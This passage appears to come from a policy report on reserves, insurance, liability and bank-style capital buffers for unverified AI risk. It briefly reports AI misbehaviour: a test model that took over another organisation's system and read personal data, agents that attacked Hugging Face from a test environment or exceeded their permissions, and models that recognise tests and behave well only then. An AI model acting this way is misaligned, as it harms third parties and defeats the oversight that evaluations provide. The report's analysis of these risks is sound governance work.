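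## Liability, insurance and bank-style buffers

A developer could also set aside money to pay for incidents, as other businesses routinely do. A manufacturer that sells a million washing machines with a one-year guarantee, and knows from past sales that 2% will need a $100 repair, records a $2 million cost in the year it sells them. Accountants call that sum a *provision*. Accounting rules don't allow an AI developer to make a similar provision for harm that its tests may have missed.

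### What accounting rules allow

In the United States, Topic 450 of the Accounting Standards Codification requires a company to record a loss in advance if it is "probable" that the company has already incurred a liability and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. Under this rule, "general or unspecified business risks do not meet the conditions for accrual". The international standard, IAS 37, similarly requires "a present obligation" from a past event, a probable payment and "a reliable estimate" of its size. Under IAS 37, "probable" means more likely than not, while American accountants usually look for a higher probability.

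Unverified risk normally fails all these tests. The harm has not happened, nobody can show that it is likely, and estimates of its size can differ by a factor of ten or more. Even if a loss were probable, a wide range of estimates could leave the provision very small. When no figure in the range is better than any other, a company records the lowest under the American rule and the midpoint under the international one. For a loss between $10 million and $100 million, the provision would be $10 million under the American rule and $55 million under the international one.

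A company can book a provision only for a past event, so Anthropic could not book one for a break-in that next year's model might commit. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report from October 2025, describes a $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic was partly funding from its own resources. Anthropic can book that loss because the event is past and the amount is known. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a less clear case. During a test, an early version of a model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and read somebody's personal data. That event is also past, but Anthropic would need a provision only if it probably owed money and could estimate how much.

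The rules sensibly bar companies from booking a reserve against general danger, because managers could use one to hide profits in good years and release them in bad ones. Investors would then be unable to tell how the business was doing.

A company can still keep cash for emergencies. American rules let it label part of its accumulated profits as set aside for contingencies, although it may not charge losses against that amount. Anthropic has no accumulated profits to label. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that it had an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion in June 2026, mostly because the notes it had sold to investors rose in value. It also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, but Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts its commitments to rent chips and servers at $417 billion or more, which it owes however its business performs.

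### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks, including those too uncertain to appear in its accounts. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and 93 of the 335 pages are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Some of those pages describe unverified risk almost exactly. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", which could force Anthropic to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also admits it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. Anthropic had warned in an earlier draft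 that models which recognise tests significantly limit its ability to assess their safety.

Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that pauses such as its pre-training delay could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic described this delay to investors as a risk five weeks before Amodei presented it as a step towards pacing AI. The blog also quotes Amodei, who wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" in an earlier delay, when it held back Mythos from February to June.

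None of these accounts gives a dollar figure for a delay, but Anthropic's revenue allows a rough upper estimate. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so the estimate assumes that all the growth depended on new models. If every release had slipped by six weeks, or 6/13 of a quarter, revenue would have been lower by a factor of 1.45^(6/13), or about 1.19, a difference of about $2.6 billion for the quarter. One delay would probably cost less, because customers would keep paying for the models they already had.

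Safety spending is just as hard to find. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, read the earlier confidential draft and found no figure for safety research, only a warning that safety work is "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. Anthropic had separately disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July.

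The risk disclosures in an IPO filing mainly protect the company. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told the Hindustan Times that once the regulator has signed off on Anthropic's disclosures, they limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes (*Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). They don't ensure that Anthropic could pay claims from people injured by its models.

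### How an insurer sets a price

Insurance is the usual way to pay for a loss that one company can't predict but that occurs fairly regularly among thousands of companies. An insurer starts with the expected loss and adds its expenses. It then adds a *loading*, an extra charge in case its estimate is too low. Finally, it charges for the capital it must hold to survive an unusually bad year, because the investors who supply that capital want a return:

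premium = expected loss + expenses + loading + (capital × return)

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 fire. It expects ten fires and $1 million in claims. If the fires are independent, a one-in-200-year result would be about 19 fires, so the insurer needs roughly $0.9 million in capital beyond the expected claims. Now suppose that it covers 1,000 companies that all use the same AI model, and that there is a 1% chance each year that one flaw costs every one of them $100,000. If investors want 10% a year, the two premiums look like this:

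| | Separate fires | One flaw in a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per customer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total claims in a one-in-200 year | $1.9 million | $100 million |
| Capital beyond expected claims | $0.9 million | $99 million |
| Yearly cost of capital per customer | $90 | $9,900 |
| Premium before expenses and loading | $1,090 | $10,900 |

The customers face the same risk in both cases, but the second group has to pay ten times as much. Many would rather go without insurance.

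The insurer of the shops also learns quickly, because within a few years it has seen dozens of fires and knows roughly how often they happen. The insurer of the AI users usually has no disasters to learn from. By the method used earlier for clean tests, three years without a disaster give a 95% upper limit of 63% on the yearly probability of one, which is useless for setting a price. Those three years also involved older models. An insurer that doesn't know whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand has to add a huge safety margin to the premium or refuse to provide cover.

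Insurers will probably get better data on everyday harms. An analyst at the research firm Gartner estimated that deaths to which AI allegedly contributed, alone or with other factors, could exceed 2,000 worldwide by the end of 2026, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. Such cases could help an insurer price the risk of bad medical advice, but they would help little in estimating the chance of a pandemic.

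Covering several developers also spreads the risk less than it seems to. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at *any* leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. If an insurer also invests in AI companies, its assets could lose value just as the claims arrive.

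### What insurers cover

OpenAI had reportedly secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder. That is a fifth of Anthropic's settlement and would cover 0.15% of the losses from a $200 billion disaster. Insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover, partly because they feared enormous jury awards. OpenAI was considering insuring itself with some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Victims could claim against this money, but OpenAI would still control it and could spend it on other things, such as chips, before they did.

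National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise. Anthropic may also be unable to get cover for some lesser liabilities on reasonable terms. The capital calculation above supports Anthropic's main point, although a company seeking investors has some reason to list every conceivable risk.

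Businesses that *use* AI have more insurance options, but with large gaps between them. Many older policies never mention AI and so may cover it by default. Insurers are starting to exclude it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 American states by mid-2026. A filed exclusion doesn't necessarily appear in every policy, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. It considers older exclusions, such as those for data or professional services, the greater worry for now.

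The scope of an insurance exclusion depends heavily on its wording. An exclusion of claims "for" an AI error is fairly narrow, while an exclusion of any claim "arising out of" AI output might apply even if AI played only an incidental part in the loss.

Some AI-specific insurance policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Taken literally, that exclusion could apply to nearly every large language model.

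A hospital could pay for three insurance policies and still have no cover if its AI system recommends the wrong dose and a patient is hurt. Its cyber policy probably won't pay, because such policies usually exclude bodily injury. Its general liability policy may have a new AI exclusion. Its AI policy may not apply either, if it names a model that the supplier has since replaced.

The insurance market for AI may improve. Insurers once excluded hacking from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for it, and National Law Review expects AI to follow the same path. Specialists quoted by Digi24 disagree about whether AI needs separate policies, since it mostly causes familiar kinds of damage in new ways. Insurers might also impose safety standards on their customers before governments do. These developments are most plausible for moderate losses that recur often enough for insurers to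 count them.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for risks that no insurer could cover. He argues that ordinary liability gives a developer that considers only its own money too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. A developer that caused a trillion-dollar disaster would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court left to order payment. Regulatory fines don't solve this problem, because their ceilings don't depend on the harm.

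Weil would apply *strict liability* to advanced AI. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, which is already the rule when a blasting company damages someone's house. Courts would add *punitive damages*, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident showed that the developer had also risked an uninsurable one. Weil would drop the usual American requirement that the conduct be malicious or reckless. The amount would depend on how much risk the developer should have known it was taking.

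Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in uninsurable damage. The expected loss is $10 million. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the same fault first causes a smaller accident, such as an agent wiping a company's servers. For the developer to face the full $10 million on average, the court must charge:

punitive damages = $10 million ÷ 0.10 = $100 million

If the developer expects this before release, it has a reason to spend up to $10 million to remove the risk, even if no accident ever happens.

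Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that could do more harm. This would ensure that victims of moderately large accidents received compensation. An insurer would also have to examine the model and charge for its danger before release.

The main objection is that the scheme needs a smaller accident to come before the large one. If the chance of a smaller accident were 0.1% instead of 10%, the court would have to charge $10 billion. If a model behaved perfectly until it caused a catastrophe, the court would have no earlier case in which to charge damages. Weil accepts this limit and replies that the heaviest damages should fall on accidents whose causes most resemble those of a catastrophe, so that preventing those accidents also prevents catastrophes. Insurance requirements apply before any accident, and he would leave the remaining risk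 to other kinds of regulation.

This is a reasonable answer for faults that show up on a small scale first, as an agent's habit of exceeding its permissions has done, but it is weak for a model that hides its intentions. Courts would also have to estimate the one-in-100,000 chance, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the damages tenfold. The US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are constitutional, so a court might strike down a $100 million award for a $10 million accident.

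The pricing problem also affects compulsory insurance. If no insurer will offer the required cover, the requirement amounts to a ban on release. That would be sensible if insurers refused because a model was dangerous, but they may refuse only because they lack data, in which case the ban would block safe models too. A lower requirement would avoid the ban but leave the largest risks uncovered.

### How bank capital works

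Banks must prepare for unexpected losses by holding *capital*, which is funding that comes from shareholders and need not be repaid. Provisions cover the loan losses a bank expects, and capital absorbs the others before they reach depositors. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk. Suppose it holds $100 million each of safe government bonds, mortgages and company loans, with weights of 0%, 30% and 100%. Its *risk-weighted assets* are $130 million. It needs core capital equal to at least 4.5% of that, plus a 2.5% buffer, for a total of $9.1 million. If it uses part of the buffer, it may keep operating but must limit payments such as dividends. Regulators can demand up to 2.5% more when lending is growing dangerously fast, and the largest banks must hold an additional amount because their failure would hurt everyone else.

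### Mehta's buffers for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts these rules to the AI systems that developers use internally, which are often the most capable and the least regulated. A government body would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures, and developers would score each system on three measures. The scores would determine how tightly the developer had to restrict each system.

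The first measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is a rough guide to how much damage a misaligned model could do. It plays the part of a bank's risk-weighted assets:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. If the regulator is unsure of a value, it uses the upper end of the plausible range, so a developer that reveals little gets a worse score.

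The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find faults. It multiplies each group's hours by a weight for independence and another for access. The access weight is 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for the public interface alone. The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses tools with restraint when testers pressure it.

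Mehta works through an example of a research agent that about 400 employees use. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has broad access to tools and a persistent memory but can't release software by itself, so its autonomy is about 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85). Its reach is about 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25), which is higher than a sealed system's because the agent can write to an internal pipeline that feeds the company's products. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25. The first two rows below are Mehta's results, and the other two show what happens if the developer removes one of the uncertainties and the best guess proves right.

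| What the regulator knows | Autonomy | Reach | Compute at risk (× 10^25) | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses for both | 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 | No |
| Both uncertain | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Autonomy known, reach uncertain | 0.70 | 0.25 | 5.25 | Yes |
| Reach known, autonomy uncertain | 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.8 | No |

Mehta blames the strict result on the developer's incomplete disclosure of the agent's tools. But full disclosure alone would leave the model in the strictest tier. To leave that tier, the developer must narrow the range for reach by proving how far the agent's work can spread, which would be enough even without disclosing the remaining tools.

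The testing hours come out as follows:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the developer is 412 short. Closing the gap would take another 1,373 hours of testing by its own staff, 841 by the contractors, or 1,030 by the government institute with its present access. With full access, the institute would need only 412. The weights therefore give the developer a good reason to open the model's internals to independent testers.

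The agent's robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Because the agent failed on all three measures, the developer must restrict its network access and stop it from writing to the pipeline until outsiders have audited it. The developer must also arrange independent testing and may not give the agent more users or tools.

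These buffers hold back access, time and staff rather than money, which makes them more useful against irreversible harm than a fund would be. But Mehta gives no formula that turns the three scores into an amount, so the AI developer gets a list of restrictions that somebody has chosen by judgment, whereas a bank can calculate that it needs $9.1 million.

### How far the banking comparison holds

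Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and the thresholds illustrative, and proposes a pilot project to set better ones. The proposal includes no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether models with worse scores cause more incidents. Mehta also suggests exercises in which one team stages a theft or a security breach and another responds. These would test the reporting system more directly than they would test the scores.

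The scores can also be gamed. A developer could reach 1,000 weighted hours without outside testers by having its own staff test for 3,333 hours, which is about 21 people working full-time for four weeks. A separate minimum for independent hours would prevent this. A model that recognises when it is being tested could earn a high robustness score by behaving well only during tests.

Banks have gamed their risk weights by choosing favourable assumptions in their own models. Regulators responded with a floor that stops a bank's own method from bringing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits. In the worked example, copying the 72.5% floor would still let the developer report 4.6 × 10^25 instead of 6.4 × 10^25 and so escape the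 strictest tier.

Scoring autonomy against the rest of the industry would also loosen a company's restrictions when a rival took more risk, as the competitor clauses in developers' own policies do. If a competitor built an agent twice as autonomous, this agent's range would halve and its cautious score would fall to 3.2 × 10^25, although it would be as dangerous as before. A fixed scale would avoid this.

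Reach is also uncertain because a sealed test system scores close to zero, yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. Mehta partly anticipates this by setting a small minimum reach for very capable models, but doesn't say how large it should be.

Mehta lists several differences between AI and banking. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but nothing comparable exists for a model's capability. Lending booms build up over years, while AI changes within weeks or months, so its supervisors have less time to think. Markets also don't continually price a developer's risk to others. Anthropic's shares have traded since November, but shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they have little reason to price in harm beyond that.

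Critics could therefore say that the scheme resembles bank regulation but lacks the conditions that make bank regulation work, and so gives false assurance. Mehta raises this objection and replies that the scores are a way to start measuring, which pilot projects can correct or refute. That is a fair defence of a trial, but it does not yet justify using the scores to decide whether a company may use a dangerous model.

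Banks also have a *lender of last resort*. When their buffers fail in a panic, a central bank can lend them enough to keep running, because it can create money. An AI developer's precautions would have to work the first time, because nobody can provide a similar rescue once a misaligned model has spread through other people's computers or a pathogen has started to circulate.

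## Whether a standard reserve can be justified

Other fields set standard reserves, and some started with very little data. Toxicologists divide the dose that looks harmless in animals by 100, aircraft designers multiply the expected load by 1.5, and British officials have added fixed percentages to the estimated cost of public projects. Whether AI developers could use a similar rule depends on what each number is applied to, what evidence supports it, and when people may depart from it.

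### The hundredfold factor in toxicology

To find out how much of a chemical people can safely eat each day, toxicologists feed it to animals, find the highest dose that causes no observable harm, and divide that dose by 100. If the highest such dose for rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other allows for some people being more sensitive than others.

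The factor of 100 had no data behind it at first. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces it to two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who set it arbitrarily. An international expert committee endorsed it in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". At that time the factor also had to cover the possibility that chemicals do more harm together than separately. By the early 1980s regulators had dropped that purpose but kept the number. When the toxicologist Andrew Renwick later divided each factor of ten into smaller factors, he chose ones that still multiplied to 100, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

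Later evidence suggests that a factor of ten covers most chemicals but not all. One comparison of 61 cancer drugs found that for 37% of them, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate. The share was 19% with rats and 3% with dogs. Cancer drugs are an unusual sample and the patients were seriously ill, so the shares for food chemicals may differ. Martin and colleagues also point out that no binding rule defines how much risk may remain at the limit. Without such a target, it is hard to say whether a factor of 100 is too high or too low.

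The European Food Safety Authority still uses 100 as its default, but lets evidence replace individual parts of it. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) splits the factor for differences between animals and people into 4 for how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and 2.5 for how strongly tissues react to it. If measurements for a particular chemical show that the first difference is only 1.5, the whole factor becomes 1.5 × 2.5 × 10 = 37.5, and the limit in the rat example rises from 0.5 to 1.3 milligrams. If the measured difference is 8, the factor becomes 200 and the limit falls to 0.25 milligrams.

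Bennekou and colleagues have much better evidence for one of the other defaults. When toxicologists have only a 90-day study, they divide the harmless dose by a further two to allow for lifelong exposure. An analysis of 2,200 rat studies on 436 pesticide ingredients found that the harmless dose stayed much the same whether a study lasted two weeks or two years. In most other analyses, the harmless dose in shorter studies was on average 1 to 2.6 times the dose in longer ones. Researchers could calculate these ratios because they had measured the harmless dose in both shorter and longer studies for hundreds of substances.

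The factor of 100 allows for familiar kinds of difference between a rat and a person, and toxicologists don't expect it to make up for missing studies. The guidance gives no default number for those, or for unusually severe harm. Toxicologists should first try to get better data. If they can't, experts choose an extra factor for that case and justify it. Unverified risk from AI consists largely of missing evidence and severe harm, so its closest parallel in toxicology is this extra factor, which experts have declined to standardise.

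Dividing by a fixed number also rewards weak tests. A study with few animals is more likely to miss a harm, so a higher dose looks harmless and the limit for people goes up. Toxicologists can avoid this with a *benchmark dose*. They choose a small effect, estimate the dose that causes it, and use the lower confidence bound of that estimate, which makes the limit for people stricter when the study is small.

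An AI rule would need the same correction. If a model fails every test attack, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, multiplying its success rate by any factor gives zero. The rule would have to multiply the upper confidence limit on that rate instead, which falls as the developer runs more tests.

### An extra factor of ten for children

American law adds another factor of ten to protect children from pesticides. In 1988 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study how vulnerable children are to pesticide residues in food. *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection* describes the resulting 1993 report as a main reason why American policy began to give children more protection. The Food Quality Protection Act, which followed in 1996, was also a political compromise, because industry wanted relief from an older, very rigid rule against carcinogens in processed food.

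With the extra factor, regulators divide the animal dose by 1,000 instead of 100, which lowers the limit in the rat example to 0.05 milligrams. Naidenko (2020) explains in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* that the factor covers harm before and after birth as well as gaps in the data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it would be safe for infants and children.

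This margin is a closer model for AI than the factor of 100, because Congress intended it partly to cover missing evidence and put the burden of proof on whoever wants a smaller one. But the statute sets it at a round number that was not derived by comparing past estimates with outcomes.

The exception for reliable data has caused most of the argument. *Pesticides and environmental injustice in the USA* praises the EPA's early guidance, under which the agency would lean towards applying the factor when scientists were unsure whether it was necessary, but argues that children still lack the protection they need. Critics can examine each departure from the default because the law states it. Naidenko, who worked for the campaign group Environmental Working Group, reviewed 59 assessments published between 2011 and 2019 to see how the EPA had applied the factor. The EU's margin for AI could not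 be checked in this way because it has no number.

### Aircraft structures and public projects

Aircraft designers start from the *limit load*, the largest force they expect a part to bear in service, for example in a severe gust. Airliner structures must generally withstand 1.5 times that load without breaking. This factor dates from the 1930s. Engineers usually attribute it to experience with the aircraft of the time and to the aluminium alloys then in use, which broke at roughly 1.5 times the stress at which they began to bend permanently.

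That was a rough basis, but manufacturers can test a wing's strength directly by bending it in a factory until the load reaches 150% of the limit load. In 2006 an Airbus A380 wing broke slightly short of that, and Airbus strengthened the design. The rules also require extra factors for parts such as castings, whose strength varies more. Decades of flying have since supplied much of the evidence that was missing when the 1.5 factor was chosen, although the safety record is also partly due to good maintenance and inspection.

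AI has no equivalent of the limit load. A developer doesn't know the most skilful attack its model will face, so it can't test the model against one that is 50% more skilful.

The British percentages are based more directly on past errors. In the early 2000s the Treasury told officials to correct for optimism by raising their estimates for public projects, based on a review of 50 large projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. Officials were to start from an upper rate and reduce it as they showed they had dealt with the usual causes of overruns. For construction costs, the rates went from 24% down to 2% for standard buildings and from 66% down to 6% for unusual civil engineering. For equipment and development projects, they went from 200% down to 10%.

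In a 2004 study for the Department for Transport, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI based the reserve rate on the chance of an overrun that officials would accept. Adding 40% to a railway's estimated cost gave an even chance of staying within the budget, and adding 57% gave an 80% chance. For roads, the figures were 15% and 32%.

These uplifts work because officials record an estimated cost in pounds and later learn the actual cost in pounds. A rate means little unless someone has decided how often it may turn out to be too small, and a 20% chance of overspending on a railway is much easier to accept than a 20% chance of a catastrophe.

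### The case for a standard AI reserve

The argument for a standard reserve for AI rests on four claims: developers tend to be too optimistic, competition leads them to shrink any margin left to their discretion, outsiders can check compliance with a common rule, and a crude minimum is better than none.

Developers have reasons to be optimistic about the safety of their models. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that a company with a commercial interest in launching will design its tests to confirm that the model is ready, and will cut short the search for failures when competitors are close. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how many estimates were too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before release are an unreliable guide to how models behave in real use, but unreliable tests can err in either direction. OpenAI underestimated the danger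 of its own hacking test before its agents attacked Hugging Face, while Anthropic's safety team feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more dangerous than it turned out to be.

AI developers have no record of estimates and losses like the one behind the Treasury's percentages. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) lists 52 publicly reported safety incidents between March 2016 and January 2026, or about five a year. Such a list can't be used to measure how optimistic developers were unless they had published an estimate beforehand. In the paper's assessment, ordinary controls, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, could have prevented 40 of the 52. Most of these incidents are therefore better evidence for applying known safeguards than for a larger reserve.

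There is more evidence that voluntary margins weaken. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer, and several developers may relax their safeguards if a rival does. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, records that one framework replaced a promise not to release a high-risk model with permission to release it once safeguards had reduced the risk. xAI once required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. A later version of its framework promised acceptance criteria "incorporating a margin of security" but gave no number for the margin.

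None of this proves that competition was the cause. Anthropic's stated reason was that it couldn't measure the buffer. Allowing release with working safeguards may be sensible, and the developer that made this change announced it in a change log. xAI's old criterion was already lenient, since a model could pass while lying 49% of the time. Developers have also delayed models when no rule required it. Still, a company can easily shrink a margin that it can change on its own, whatever its reason, and a common rule would make that harder.

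Outsiders can check a common rule if it covers something they can count, such as days of waiting or hours of chip time. A margin in capability or risk is harder to check because it has no common unit. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether it picks from a list of answers or writes its own. A developer that needs a margin of ten points might reach it by changing the format. A regulator could prescribe the format, but developers would have a reason to train models for that format, and the results would be less informative about agents that work for hours with many tools.

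Measuring every risk in deaths or dollars would solve the problem of units in principle, but the estimates for AI are too unreliable. Even industries with better estimates haven't settled on one number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. That is a 100,000-fold difference, so an AI regulator would have no single established figure to copy.

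A crude minimum is probably better than nothing for frequent, moderate harms. If agents wrongly delete a few hundred files a month, planning for twice as many is a reasonable precaution, even if nobody can justify that exact multiple. For rare catastrophes, such a minimum achieves almost nothing. In the earlier example of a possible $1 trillion disaster, adding 50% to the expected loss gives a reserve of $1.5 billion, or 0.15% of the damage. For loss of control over a model, Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data for calculating even the average.

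A single rate would also treat very different systems alike. The same percentage could delay a harmless tool for summarising documents and be far too small for an agent that can break into power stations. Toxicologists have this problem too. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* warns that applying the standard factor rigidly can overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty for a particular substance. But toxicologists at least apply their factor to the same kind of quantity every time, a dose per kilogram of body weight.

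A developer that has met the required rate may also regard the question of safety as closed. Something similar has happened with chemicals. After regulators had stopped counting mixtures among the reasons for the factor of 100, the European Commission's scientific committees still relied on the factor's supposed caution when they judged that mixtures were unlikely to do harm at permitted doses. Martin and colleagues consider that reasoning unfounded.

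British safety law offers a partial remedy, which Koessler and colleagues describe. Many industries set one level of risk that is never acceptable and a lower one that requires no further action. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An AI developer under such a rule couldn't stop at the minimum if a cheap safeguard was still available. Critics call the standard vague, and enforcing it would require a regulator with enough staff to argue about what is disproportionate.

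### Four designs

The simplest standard reserve is a flat percentage, such as a rule that every developer must keep its assessed risk at least 20% below its own limit. If the limit is a 10% success rate for criminals attempting a cyberattack, a model assessed at 7.9% passes, although one new jailbreak could triple that rate to about 24%. The developer can also avoid the rule's effect by raising its limit. If it raises the limit to 12.5%, a model assessed at 10% passes, even though its risk equals the old limit. A regulator would therefore have to fix the limit as well as the percentage.

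A regulator could instead set a separate rate for each tier of risk, much as the Treasury did for different kinds of project. Low-risk models might need a twofold margin, medium-risk ones fivefold and the most dangerous twentyfold. This suits the variety of AI systems better, but a model's tier also depends on the tests. If testers badly under-elicit a model, it is placed in the lowest tier and gets the smallest margin when it needs the largest. Developers would also have a reason to present a model as just below the next tier. Mehta expects any fixed thresholds to encourage this and would let them change with the industry.

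Toxicologists set a default that evidence can change. The earlier illustration of an EU margin statement multiplied a model's tested risk by 12: two for under-elicitation, two for later improvements and three for new jailbreaks. A regulator could make 12 the default. If a developer showed that outside testers had never found more than 1.2 times the success rate its own staff had found, it could replace the first factor with 1.2, and the total would fall to 1.2 × 2 × 3 = 7.2. With a limit of 10% on the multiplied risk, the highest tested rate at which it could release the model would rise from 0.83% to 1.4%. If outside testers had found four times the staff's rate, the total would instead rise to 24, and the highest tested rate allowed would fall to 0.42%.

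The exact default matters less in this design because it mainly decides who has to prove what. Developers also gain by doing research that narrows the uncertainty. But the dispute over the children's factor suggests that developers would fight hard over what counts as reliable evidence. Evidence from a model that recognises tests should not lower the default, since the model may have produced the results its developer wanted. The rule must also let evidence raise the factor, or developers will submit only the favourable studies.

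The last design standardises the procedure but sets no number. Each developer would have to state what its margin multiplies, how much it allows for each uncertainty and why, and how often it expects events to exceed the margin. It would later have to report whether they did. The EU's code already covers part of this, but a developer can comply without giving figures. Bennekou and colleagues similarly describe the aim of their own guidance as harmonisation rather than standardisation, because assessors may always depart from a default if they explain why.

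A developer could follow this procedure perfectly and still keep a margin of only 1%. Everyone could see how small the margin was, which might embarrass the company but would not stop the release.

| Problem | Flat percentage | Rate for each tier | Default that evidence can change | Procedure without a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record of losses | Unsolved | Unsolved | Partly solved | Solved over time for common harms |
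| No common unit | Unsolved | Partly solved if each kind of risk has its own tiers | Partly solved if each kind of risk has its own default | Solved, since each developer names its unit |
| Harms that no average describes | Unsolved | Unsolved | Unsolved | Partly solved, since a developer can limit access instead |
| Very different systems | Unsolved | Partly solved | Mostly solved | Solved |
| Gaming | Unsolved | Unsolved | Partly solved if outsiders review the evidence | Partly solved if outsiders check the outcomes |
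| Compliance counts as permission | Unsolved | Unsolved | Partly solved | Partly solved |
| Competition thins the margin | Solved if the regulator also sets the limit | Mostly solved | Mostly solved | Unsolved |

The flat percentage is the weakest design, since its only real advantage is simplicity and it loses most of that once a regulator has to set limits for every kind of risk. Of the last two designs, only the default resists competitive pressure, but it needs a defensible starting number, which the procedure does not. They work better in sequence. A regulator could begin with the procedure, collect a few years of data on margins and outcomes, and then set defaults for the kinds of harm where the data are good enough. In the meantime, it could set provisional defaults for the most dangerous abilities, if it presented them as a choice about caution and not as a measurement.

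### What calibration would take

To find out whether margins are large enough, somebody has to record each one before release and check later whether events exceeded it. Suppose developers do this for 20 releases and events never exceed a margin. By the method used earlier for clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of excesses is:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

Twenty successes in a row are therefore compatible with margins that fail in one release out of seven. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 clean releases, and bringing it below 1% would take 299. If five developers each released four major models a year, 299 releases would take about 15 years, and the early ones would provide little evidence about the latest models. One excess in the first 20 releases would raise the limit to about 22%. If people noticed only half of all excesses, even a clean record of 20 would be compatible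 with a true rate of 28%.

A regulator can learn faster by recording how far each forecast missed, not just whether events exceeded the margin. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains how this works for chemicals. Toxicologists look at how a quantity varies across many substances and choose a factor large enough to cover the share of cases they want to protect. If they are also unsure how much the quantity varies, they need a larger factor to cover the same share.

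For AI, the quantity would be the actual rate of a harm divided by the forecast rate. Suppose forecasts are right on average and about two-thirds of them are within a factor of 2.5 of the truth, in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor that covers 95% of cases is:

2.5^1.645 ≈ 4.5

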